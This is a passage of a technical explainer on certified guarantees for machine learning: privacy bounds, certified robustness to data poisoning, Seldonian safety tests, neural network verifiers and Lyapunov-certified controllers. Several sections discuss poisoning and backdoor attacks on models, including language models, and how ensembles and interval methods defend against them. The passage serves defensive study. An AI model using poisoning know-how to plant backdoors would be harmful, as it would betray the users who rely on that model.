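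These proofs cover only parts of a real system. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* lists the library's components as clipping, noise addition, batch selection, accounting and auditing. Neither SampCert nor Sato's work verifies this code. SampCert's generators are also a poor fit for it because they return whole numbers, and gradients are not whole numbers. Training VaultGemma, for example, required at least 100 trillion noise values for such gradients. A complete proof would have to cover rounding in the clipped gradients, the random choice of batches and the program that calculates ε.

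Verification would also have to cover decisions outside the training loop. If developers train 50 private models and release the best one, choosing it uses the data and adds to the privacy loss. Even full verification of a program would not show that a company ran it, a problem that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says has received little attention.

### New data and altered data

Differential privacy also limits overfitting, because a model that depends little on any one example cannot have memorised it. To see how much this helps, take a training example x and imagine retraining with a fresh example in its place. To the retrained model, x is new data. If replacing one example changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε, then on average

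test error ≤ e^ε × training error + δ.

With a training error of 5%, the test error is at most about 5.5% for ε = 0.1 and 37% for ε = 2. If ε = 2 covers only adding or removing an example, as in the definition above, a replacement counts as two changes, so the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55, and the bound is vacuous. However, Abadi and colleagues observed only a small difference between training and test accuracy, so private training may generalise much better than this bound guarantees.

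The same reasoning limits the effect of examples that an attacker plants in the training data. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of returning a spam filter that lets a particular scam through. Ignoring δ, an attacker who adds k examples can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 2, the limit is 0.74% for one example, 5.5% for two and 40% for three. For four it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. With ε = 0.1, the limit stays below 100% for up to 69 examples.

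This limit applies to the probability of a bad model, while the interval bounds in the next section apply to the parameters of a particular model. It is also far too weak for text from the web, because an attacker who wrote one in every million of VaultGemma's training sequences would control about 12,700 of them.

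## Bounding every model that altered training data could produce

Differential privacy limits how much altering the training data can change the probability of getting a bad model. Another approach is to fix everything random about a training run and work out which parameters it could reach if an attacker changed up to n training examples in each batch. For a spam filter, if every model within reach labels a certain email correctly, no such attack can make the filter get that email wrong.

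Retraining on every possible altered dataset would reveal every model an attack could produce, but it is rarely practical. With only 100 examples, there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method, Abstract Gradient Training, which computes a range for each parameter that is certain to include every value training could reach. The ranges may also include values that no attack could produce, so the guarantees are sound but can be much weaker than the truth.

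### One interval for each parameter

The method runs alongside ordinary SGD and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. Each training step then works as follows:

1. For every example in the batch, bound its gradient over all parameters within the current limits. This accounts for changes the attacker made to earlier batches.
2. Bound each gradient again, this time also allowing the attacker to alter that example.
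3. For each parameter, add up the upper bounds from step 1, then add the n largest increases that step 2 allows. Divide by the batch size to get an upper bound on the average gradient. Find a lower bound in the same way.
4. Lower the parameter's lower limit by the step size times the upper gradient bound. Lower its upper limit by the step size times the lower gradient bound.

The soundness proof is by induction. The initial limits contain the starting parameters. If the limits contain the parameters before a step, the gradient bounds contain the true gradient, so the new limits contain the parameters after the step. The proof is on paper and does not account for rounding in the PyTorch program that computes the limits.

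For a neural network, the first two steps use interval arithmetic. For example, if a weight is between 1 and 2 and its input is between −1 and 3, their product is between −2 and 6. The program carries such ranges forward through the layers to the loss, then back to the gradients. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, its derivative is between 0 and 1.

Bounding the possible models requires no change to the training procedure if the attacker can alter inputs and labels only by limited amounts. If the attacker can replace whole examples, they could create arbitrarily large gradients, so training has to clip every entry of every gradient to a fixed range. Private SGD also clips gradients, but it limits their length rather than each entry.

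After training, interval arithmetic also gives a range for each class's score on a test example. If one class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, all reachable models predict that class. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that have a guaranteed prediction that is correct.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the initial parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the step size. A run with a different random seed needs its own certificate. The limit n applies to each batch, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who can alter n examples in the whole dataset, even if they all fall in one batch.

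### How the intervals grow

A model with one parameter shows why the bounds can become too wide. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y, and all we know about the label y is that it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Let θ start at 0 and the step size be 0.1.

In the first step, the gradient is between −1.1 and −0.9, so θ moves to between 0.09 and 0.11, which is its exact range. In the second step, the upper bound on the gradient is 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79 and the lower bound is 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01. The new limits on θ are 0.09 + 0.079 = 0.169 and 0.11 + 0.101 = 0.211. But after two steps θ is always 0.19y, so its true range is 0.171 to 0.209.

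The mistake is using θ = 0.09 for the parameter and θ = 0.11 for its gradient when computing the lower limit. This calculation does not account for the fact that the gradient rises with θ, which in real training pulls a higher θ back towards the other possible values. Each step therefore multiplies the true width by 0.9 and adds 0.02, whereas the method multiplies the computed width by 1.1 and adds 0.02.

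| Steps | Computed width | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2,756 | 0.20 |

After 100 steps the computed interval runs from about −1,377 to 1,379, although every possible run ends between about 0.9 and 1.1.

In this example, writing the update as 0.9θ + 0.1y solves the problem because θ then appears only once. Neural network updates have no such simple formula. For linear models, *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Its gradient step is exact, but the zonotope's description grows exponentially with the number of steps.

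Models with several parameters have another source of looseness, because step 3 chooses the n worst examples separately for each parameter. Suppose the attacker can alter only one email. Altering email A would change one weight the most, and altering email B would change another the most. The method allows for both changes at once.

### Four experiments

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger batches reduce the effect of each altered example, and shorter runs give the intervals less time to grow. The table shows their settings and the time per step, with the time for ordinary training in brackets.

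| Task | Training examples | Batch size | Passes | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 (0.12) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 (1.1) |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 (0.10) |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 53 (42) |

The MNIST run had only three steps, each using every image. The extra computation was modest in most cases, but it made the retinal run almost ten times slower.

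A network with 50 hidden neurons, trained on household power use data, had a meaningful limit on its error even when the attacker could slightly alter every example in each batch. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. A larger step size made the model learn faster but also made the guarantee deteriorate faster.

The retinal network first learned to tell healthy scans from diseased ones without seeing any scans with drusen, a type of deposit. Sosnin and colleagues then trained its final layer on batches in which half the scans showed drusen. When the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this extra training. When the attacker could mislabel fewer, the extra training was guaranteed to improve accuracy.

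The steering network predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The experiment trained only its last few layers, using a video with difficult lighting. The upper bound on its error rose with the number of labels the attacker could alter and depended strongly on how much each label could be changed.

Sosnin and colleagues also simulated attacks. On the household data, the altered runs stayed close to the normal one, well inside the computed limits. The attacks were simple, so this does not show how much closer to the limits a better attack could get.

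In tests on MNIST where the attacker could change only labels, an ensemble had higher certified accuracy than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting. The ensemble was a group of models that vote, each trained on a separate part of the data. It took about 20 hours to train, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

### Ensembles that make the proof easy

The ensemble method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). A fixed rule assigns each training example to one part of the data regardless of the other examples, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part and at most one model's vote.

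Suppose 3,000 models vote on an image, with 2,000 votes for "7" and 900 for "1". Each changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two. Even if 549 votes switched from "7" to "1", "7" would still lead by 1,451 to 1,449, so 549 insertions or deletions cannot change the prediction. In general, k changes cannot alter the prediction if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

This proof works for any learner, even one with bugs, because it does not involve gradients or the shape of the loss. However, the learner must return the same model whenever it trains on the same data. This requires fixed random seeds and repeatable arithmetic, which GPUs do not always provide.

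Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they certified the same proportion against only nine. One reason is that harder tasks need more data, and splitting the data leaves each model with little. In the MNIST comparison, each of the 3,000 models had only about 20 labels. If attackers can change only labels, the models can share features learned from all the images. Every prediction still requires running the whole ensemble. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example.

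Researchers disagree about whether these ensembles protect against backdoors, in which altered training data teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small mark on an image. Sosnin and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot reason about such attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the ensembles do protect against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The vote guarantee does hold for an image that contains a trigger, but it only establishes that altering the training data does not change the prediction for that image, so the prediction could still be wrong.

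Another version trains each model on a random sample. If each sample has 100 examples out of 60,000 and an attacker has altered ten, a sample contains none of the altered ones with probability 98.3%. The attack can therefore change any class's expected share of the vote by at most 1.7 percentage points. The user has to estimate these shares from a limited number of models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random sampling with noise added to inputs and labels, and gives one method for certifying many such combinations.

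### Exact answers for small models

Mixed-integer programming can also remove the looseness of the intervals without changing the learner. It treats the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Binary variables record whether the attacker altered each example and whether each ReLU is on or off, and equations link the parameters before and after each training step. A solver then finds the highest and lowest values each final parameter can take.

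In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, with an attacker who could flip one label.

| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Exact problem for each step | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact problem for the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

They checked the last result by retraining the model with each label flipped in turn. Each limit was reached by at least one of the retrained models, so none of the intervals could be narrower.

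Solving each step exactly removed less than half the width. The solver still passed only intervals from one step to the next, and intervals do not record which parameter values occur together or which label the attacker had already flipped. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) also solves a separate problem for each step and gets tighter bounds than methods that use looser approximations.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, solved a single optimization problem to find the worst possible attack on a model's accuracy. Their models had one linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a sound bound. Interval methods could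 not guarantee accuracy above 0% in these tests, partly because each example matters more in a small dataset.

### Infinitely wide networks

Very wide networks are easier to analyse because training behaves more and more like a simpler method as the number of neurons in each layer grows. This method compares inputs using a fixed formula, the neural tangent kernel. With a squared loss, its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs.

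For example, suppose four training examples have the label +1 and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prediction is the weighted sum of the labels, which is 1, and its sign gives the class. Flipping the first label lowers the prediction to 0.2, which is still positive. That label has the largest weight, so no other single flip can change the class either. Flipping the second label as well lowers the prediction to −0.4, which changes the class.

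*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use this kernel to certify networks against altered inputs. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave exact results for altered labels, but its method was practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster method that handles MNIST and CIFAR-10. These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they do not certify the finite networks people train.

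Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined their method with ensembles. The usual certificate for an ensemble assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the other class. Changing three votes would change the result, so the usual certificate covers only two flips. If each model's vote is known to survive any 49 flips, an attacker needs at least 150 flips to change three votes, and the certificate covers 149.

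On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten infinitely wide networks with this extra information tolerated up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than an ensemble of 1,000 with the usual certificate. Splitting the data into many small parts is therefore not always necessary. When Abstract Gradient Training was used to supply this information for finite networks, its limits reportedly became useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

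### Deleting training data

The same intervals can help when people ask a company to delete their data. For each step, the program bounds the average gradient after removing any n examples from the batch. If every model within the final limits makes the same prediction, retraining without those examples would not change that prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests that a company could keep using a model for such predictions until it receives more than n deletion requests. The deleted data would still influence the model, though, and the guarantee assumes that retraining uses the same initial parameters and data order.

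On a dataset of 3,000 points, deletion gave the tightest limits of the four kinds of change tested, because the attacker cannot introduce new values. Stable predictions also need less noise to protect privacy. If no set of n replacements can change a yes-or-no prediction, the noise can shrink in proportion to exp(−nε/6), where ε is the privacy parameter from the previous section. With ε = 2 and n = 15, this factor is about 0.007. Adding this noise protects the answers to queries, but not a model the company publishes.

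### The largest models so far

The 2025 paper on Abstract Gradient Training reused the four experiments from 2024, so the method's largest dataset is still the two million household records. Its largest network is still the steering model, for which the guarantee covered training only in the last few layers.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend ensembles to language models. They split the data used to adapt a pretrained model and have the resulting models vote on each token. Changing one token changes the context for every later one, so guarantees for single tokens do not simply add up to a guarantee for a whole answer.

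For text, it is often unnecessary to prevent every change in a model's output. If someone asks how to clean a kitchen counter, a different first word does no harm, but advice to mix bleach with ammonia does. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many examples an attacker would have to alter to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models cast 60 votes for one token, 38 for a second and 2 for a harmful third. An attacker could tie the first two by changing 11 votes, but would have to change 32 to make the harmful token win.

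Researchers used an ensemble of models that vote on each token to certify that an attacker who altered up to 0.5% of the data could not make a model call a software tool in certain harmful ways. For models trained on human preferences, they could guarantee that the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same. In tests with real backdoor attacks, the ensemble cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, running every model for each token makes answers slow, and the guarantee covers only the data used to adapt the models. If an attacker has altered the text used to pretrain a model that the whole ensemble shares, this could affect every vote.

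## Returning a model only if it passes a check

Abstract Gradient Training has to follow every step of a training run, and its bounds usually loosen as the run proceeds. Alternatively, a learner can search for a model by any method and release it only with a certificate, which is checkable evidence that this particular model has the required property. This design requires no proof about training. The perceptron checker described earlier works this way.

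Only the checker has to be proved correct. However, the learner may return nothing, either because the search found no suitable model or because the checker could not confirm the one it found.

### Seldonian algorithms

The check can be statistical. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), gave this version a general form and named it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of bad behaviour, g, which is positive when a model is unacceptable, and a failure probability δ. A learner a, trained on random data D, has to satisfy

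Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, g could be the share of genuine emails that a spam filter blocks, minus a limit of 10%. The user only needs to know how to estimate g from data, not its exact value for any filter.

The learner splits its data into two parts. In candidate selection, it uses one part to choose a single model that should perform well and pass the safety test. In the safety test, it uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", which counts as acceptable behaviour.

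Suppose the safety test uses 1,000 genuine emails and δ is 0.05. Only underestimates of the harm matter here, so the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Its margin is

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.039.

The filter passes if it blocks at most 61 of the test emails (6.1%). If its true blocking rate is above 10%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. As with any held-out test, this assumes that the test emails are independent draws from the same source as future ones.

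An acceptable filter can still fail the test. One that blocks 5% of genuine emails passes about 95% of the time, but one that blocks 8% passes less than 2% of the time. Candidate selection therefore has to account for the test rather than just aim for 10%. The test becomes less strict with more data. With 10,000 emails, a filter can block up to 8.8% of them and still pass. With fewer than 150, the margin exceeds 10%, so the learner would reject even a filter that blocked nothing.

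The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to each model it releases. If the search only ever finds bad filters, the test releases at most 5% of them, but every filter it releases is bad.

Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which gives a tighter bound by assuming that averages follow a normal distribution. In this example, it would accept a filter with up to 85 blocked emails instead of 61. Because the assumption is only approximately true, a filter with a true rate just above 10% would pass about 6% of the time instead of the promised 5%. Thomas and colleagues call learners that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

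### Grades and insulin

The experiments on grades used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with approximately 95% probability.

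Thomas and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five without losing much accuracy, although they needed enough data before they returned a classifier. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

The other main experiment concerned the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes takes before a meal. The learner had to improve on an initial dosing policy without making low blood sugar more common, using records of days on which a simulated patient followed that policy. It estimated the effects of a new policy by giving more weight to days on which the old one acted similarly. A standard learner used the same method with a penalty for low blood sugar during its search, but it often proposed policies that made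 low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian learner never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The experiment used a detailed simulator rather than patients, and Thomas and colleagues present it only as a proof of principle.

### Checking every nearby input

A statistical certificate allows some bad cases. For robustness, researchers often want a proof that no small change to a particular input can change the model's answer. Testing can't establish this because there are far too many possible changes, but interval arithmetic sometimes can.

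Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂.

The network predicts class A if the score is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), the neurons have values 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1. If each input can change by up to 0.3, x₁ is between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

- The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 2.1, and so is h₁.
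- The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −0.1 and 1.1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.1.
- The score is therefore between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 2.1 − 0 = 2.1.

The lower limit, −0.2, is negative, so the proof fails even though the prediction is safe. The lowest possible score is 0.4. As in the previous section, the intervals ignore how quantities depend on each other. The lower limit uses x₁ = 0.7 for one neuron and x₁ = 1.3 for the other.

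Splitting the input range fixes the proof. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, then h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.3, then h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1. These two cases cover every input, and the score is at least 0.1 in both.

Verifiers can also replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. The input to h₂ is between −0.1 and 1.1, and over that range h₂ never exceeds (11(x₁ − x₂) + 1.1)/12. Since h₁ is always exactly x₁ + x₂ here, the score is at least

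(x₁ + 23x₂ − 1.1)/12,

which is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. This is much closer to the true minimum because x₁ and x₂ stay in the formula until the end.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier combines these methods. The verifier first searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the inputs into smaller regions and tries again, processing tens of thousands of regions at once on a GPU. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

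### Training on the worst-case loss

Most networks are too hard to verify unless their training prepares them for it. When there are two classes and A is the correct answer, a common loss is log(1 + e^(−score)). In the example, this loss is 0.31 for the original input and 0.51 for the worst permitted change. The worst-case loss usually can't be calculated, but the interval bound of −0.2 on the score shows that it is at most 0.80. Certified training lowers this upper limit instead of the ordinary loss.

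This favours networks that are easy to check. A network that computes 2·ReLU(x₂) also has a score of 1 at the original input, but its interval bound is exactly 0.4, so the limit on its loss is 0.51 rather than 0.80.

Adversarial training attacks the network and lowers the loss on the worst input that the attack finds. That loss may be less than the true worst-case loss. The resulting networks often resist attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove it. Training only on interval bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but less accurate.

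The best recent methods therefore mix the two losses. The mixture can fall below the true worst-case loss, so it proves nothing, but a verifier checks the network afterwards. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with tighter bounds has consistently given worse results than training with plain intervals, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

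Melis and colleagues start with an adversarially trained teacher network. They then train a student network with the same structure to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, and to lower the interval bound on the student's loss.

### How much accuracy a certificate costs

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten categories. An attacker can change every colour value in a photograph by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is again the share of test images guaranteed to be classified correctly, but the guarantee now covers these changes to the image.

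The table compares the students with networks from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) and with SortNet, an older network of a different kind.

| Largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% |
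| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Obtaining certificates reduced accuracy. The teachers classified 88.67% of images correctly at the smaller size and 73.55% at the larger, about 9 and 20 percentage points more than the students. The teachers also withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% and 41.99% of images, more than any certified accuracy in the table. But when Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten images for each teacher, no attempt succeeded within the limit of 1,000 seconds.

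SortNet is easier to certify because it is built so that none of its scores can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the top score leads by more than 16/255, changes of up to 8/255 cannot overturn it, so the check is a single subtraction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats networks with such built-in limits as the clear leaders at 8/255. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, much lower than that of the two networks in the table.

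Verification time is also becoming a bottleneck. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 verification attempts on six networks for CIFAR-10 and a similar benchmark, each limited to 1,000 seconds. Almost 5% of the attempts ran out of time, and 14.33% did for a wider version of the 2/255 network in the table. The wider network's certified accuracy was only 60.28%, but it could be the more robust of the two if most of the unresolved images are safe.

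### Controllers that learn from counterexamples

A verifier can also guide training. When it rejects a model, it often finds an input on which the model violates the property, and the learner can add this counterexample to its training data and retrain. Researchers use this loop to train neural networks that control machines.

The certificate is often a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state of the machine. V must be zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. V is like the machine's remaining energy, and a machine that keeps losing energy ends up at the target.

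Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is zero, and each step changes x to 1.5x + u, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1. Let V be |x|. If the first controller uses u = −0.4x, x grows by 10% at each step, and the verifier might return x = 1 as a counterexample. After more training, the controller might use u = −x for states between −1 and 1, and push x toward zero as hard as it can outside that range. The verifier can now prove that V falls for every nonzero state between −1.9 and 1.9. But if the user asks for a proof from −3 to 3, it will return x = 3, which moves to 3.5. More training can't fix this because the controller is already pushing as hard as it can, so the user has to accept a smaller region or get no certificate.

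In two or more dimensions, a step can lower V and still leave the region that the verifier checked. The certificate therefore covers only states where V is lower than it is anywhere just outside that region. Since V falls at every step, a machine that starts in one of these states can never leave the region.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum that has to balance upright and a vehicle that has to follow a circular path. Each system has only two state variables, which for the pendulum are its angle and angular velocity. The controller has 177 parameters, and the networks for V have between 321 and 342.

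They first trained the controller to imitate a standard controller designed for a simplified version of the system, then trained V to fit that controller, and finally trained both together until the verifier accepted them. The verifier divides the states into cells and uses mixed-integer programming, as in the previous section, to bound the largest change in V within each cell. If the bound is negative in every cell, V always falls.

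Building part of the specification into V helped. One kind of network is positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier only has to check that its value falls. On the pendulum, this network passed in the first round in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. Its certificates covered an average area of 132, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, out of the 576 that the verifier checked. Another kind of network failed to get a certificate within the 15-minute limit in one of its five runs. For the vehicle, however, a simple quadratic formula for V gave a larger certified region than the neural networks once Ledesma Martin and Pauli had extended the check beyond the original area.

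The certificates leave out a small area around the target, where V falls by too little to check reliably. They therefore do not prove that the pendulum settles exactly upright.

The number of variables is a serious limit. Dividing each variable's range into 20 parts gives 400 cells for two variables but about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used a similar loop to stabilise the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained working controllers for a drone with twelve variables. But formal verification was already difficult for some of the paper's smaller systems, and it checked those only by testing.

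If a machine only needs to avoid danger, engineers can instead use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. Li and colleagues require that h never fall faster than αh, for some fixed α > 0. For example, if h is a robot's distance from a cliff and α is 1 per second, the robot can approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.1 metres per second from 0.1 metres away, and not at all once it reaches the edge.

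### From a network to a car

If we specify a whole car instead of one of its modules, as the first section described, someone still has to work out what the module must do. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind.

Let p be the car's distance from the middle of the road and p′ its distance one step earlier, with opposite signs for the two sides. At each step the car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed, and a neural network adds an amount N to the velocity. Without any change in wind or velocity, the car would repeat its last movement, p − p′. Its next position is therefore

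2p − p′ + N + (change in wind speed).

The network does not know p and p′, only sensor readings x₀ and x₁, which can each be wrong by up to 0.25. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the specification requires

|N + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

So N cancels 2p − p′ except for an error of less than 1.25 from the network, up to 0.5 from the current reading (its error of up to 0.25 is doubled), and up to 0.25 from the previous reading. The wind speed can also change by at most 1 per step. These add up to less than 3, so the car's next position is within 3 units of the middle and its next reading is within 3.25. The same argument applies to every later step.

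A network verifier checks the inequality for the trained network. A proof assistant checks the rest of the argument, which holds for any function that satisfies the inequality. The result covers a drive of any length, while tools that simulate the network and the car together can usually cover only a limited time. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants. They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely in a continuous-time model.

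### What the property leaves out

The car's certificate no longer applies if a gust changes the wind speed by 2, and it doesn't cover other cars, which are not in the model. A robustness certificate for changes of 2/255 doesn't cover a rotated photograph. It also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right, since a network that labels every image "cat" would be perfectly robust.

Statistical properties have gaps too. In the grades experiment, a model could meet the limit by predicting grades one point too high for half the women and one point too low for the other half, because the errors average to zero. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harmful behaviour that the user never considered.

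Properties of language are especially hard to write down. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for a filter that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Another program converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers took a question, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. However, a new way of asking the question could fall outside the box, and a sentence inside it might mean something else.

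### Errors in verifiers

Even if the property is right, the verifier may have bugs. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers, which attempted between 11 and 25 sets of problems each. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample:

| Verifier | Proofs and counterexamples | Incorrect or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 3,164 | 1 |
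| Vibecheck (second) | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT (third) | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (fourth) | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum (eleventh) | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate (last) | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early version that its developer describes as unfinished. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they created it mainly by giving instructions to an AI.

These counts can miss errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an incorrect claim of proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample, so a mistake that every verifier makes may go unnoticed. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, and some are deliberately hard to find, so a claim of proof probably means the verifier has a bug. Another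 benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

Rounding causes a different kind of error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. Suppose a score must stay above zero and its minimum under exact arithmetic is 0.00001. The exact network satisfies the property, but rounding could push the deployed network's score below zero.

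This also makes it harder to judge the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the property only approximately, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Counterexamples whose output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but they no longer counted as evidence against a proof.

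Some tools analyse the program that actually runs, including its rounding, but they are less capable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several on 912 problems with known answers. Most results were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead adapts certificates based on built-in limits, like SortNet's, to account for rounding.

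A verifier could also produce a proof, which a smaller and more trustworthy program would then check, much as the perceptron checker examines weights from an untrusted learner. *TorchLean* rechecks certificates from outside verifiers in Lean. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs from every entrant.

A Seldonian safety test is harder for outsiders to recheck, because its guarantee depends on how the developer used the data. Suppose a developer tests 20 harmful models, each on fresh data with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer publishes only a model that passed and its test result, outsiders can't tell that the developer tested 19 others, or whether the test data was also used in training.

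## Proving that a training run was carried out as stated

A theorem about a training procedure applies to a model only if that procedure produced the model. For example, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee holds only if Google added the specified noise at every training step, and outsiders who have only the finished weights cannot reliably check this.

A developer could convince others that a training run was carried out as stated by letting them repeat parts of it, paying someone else to do the same run, or constructing a cryptographic proof.

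### Repeating some of the steps

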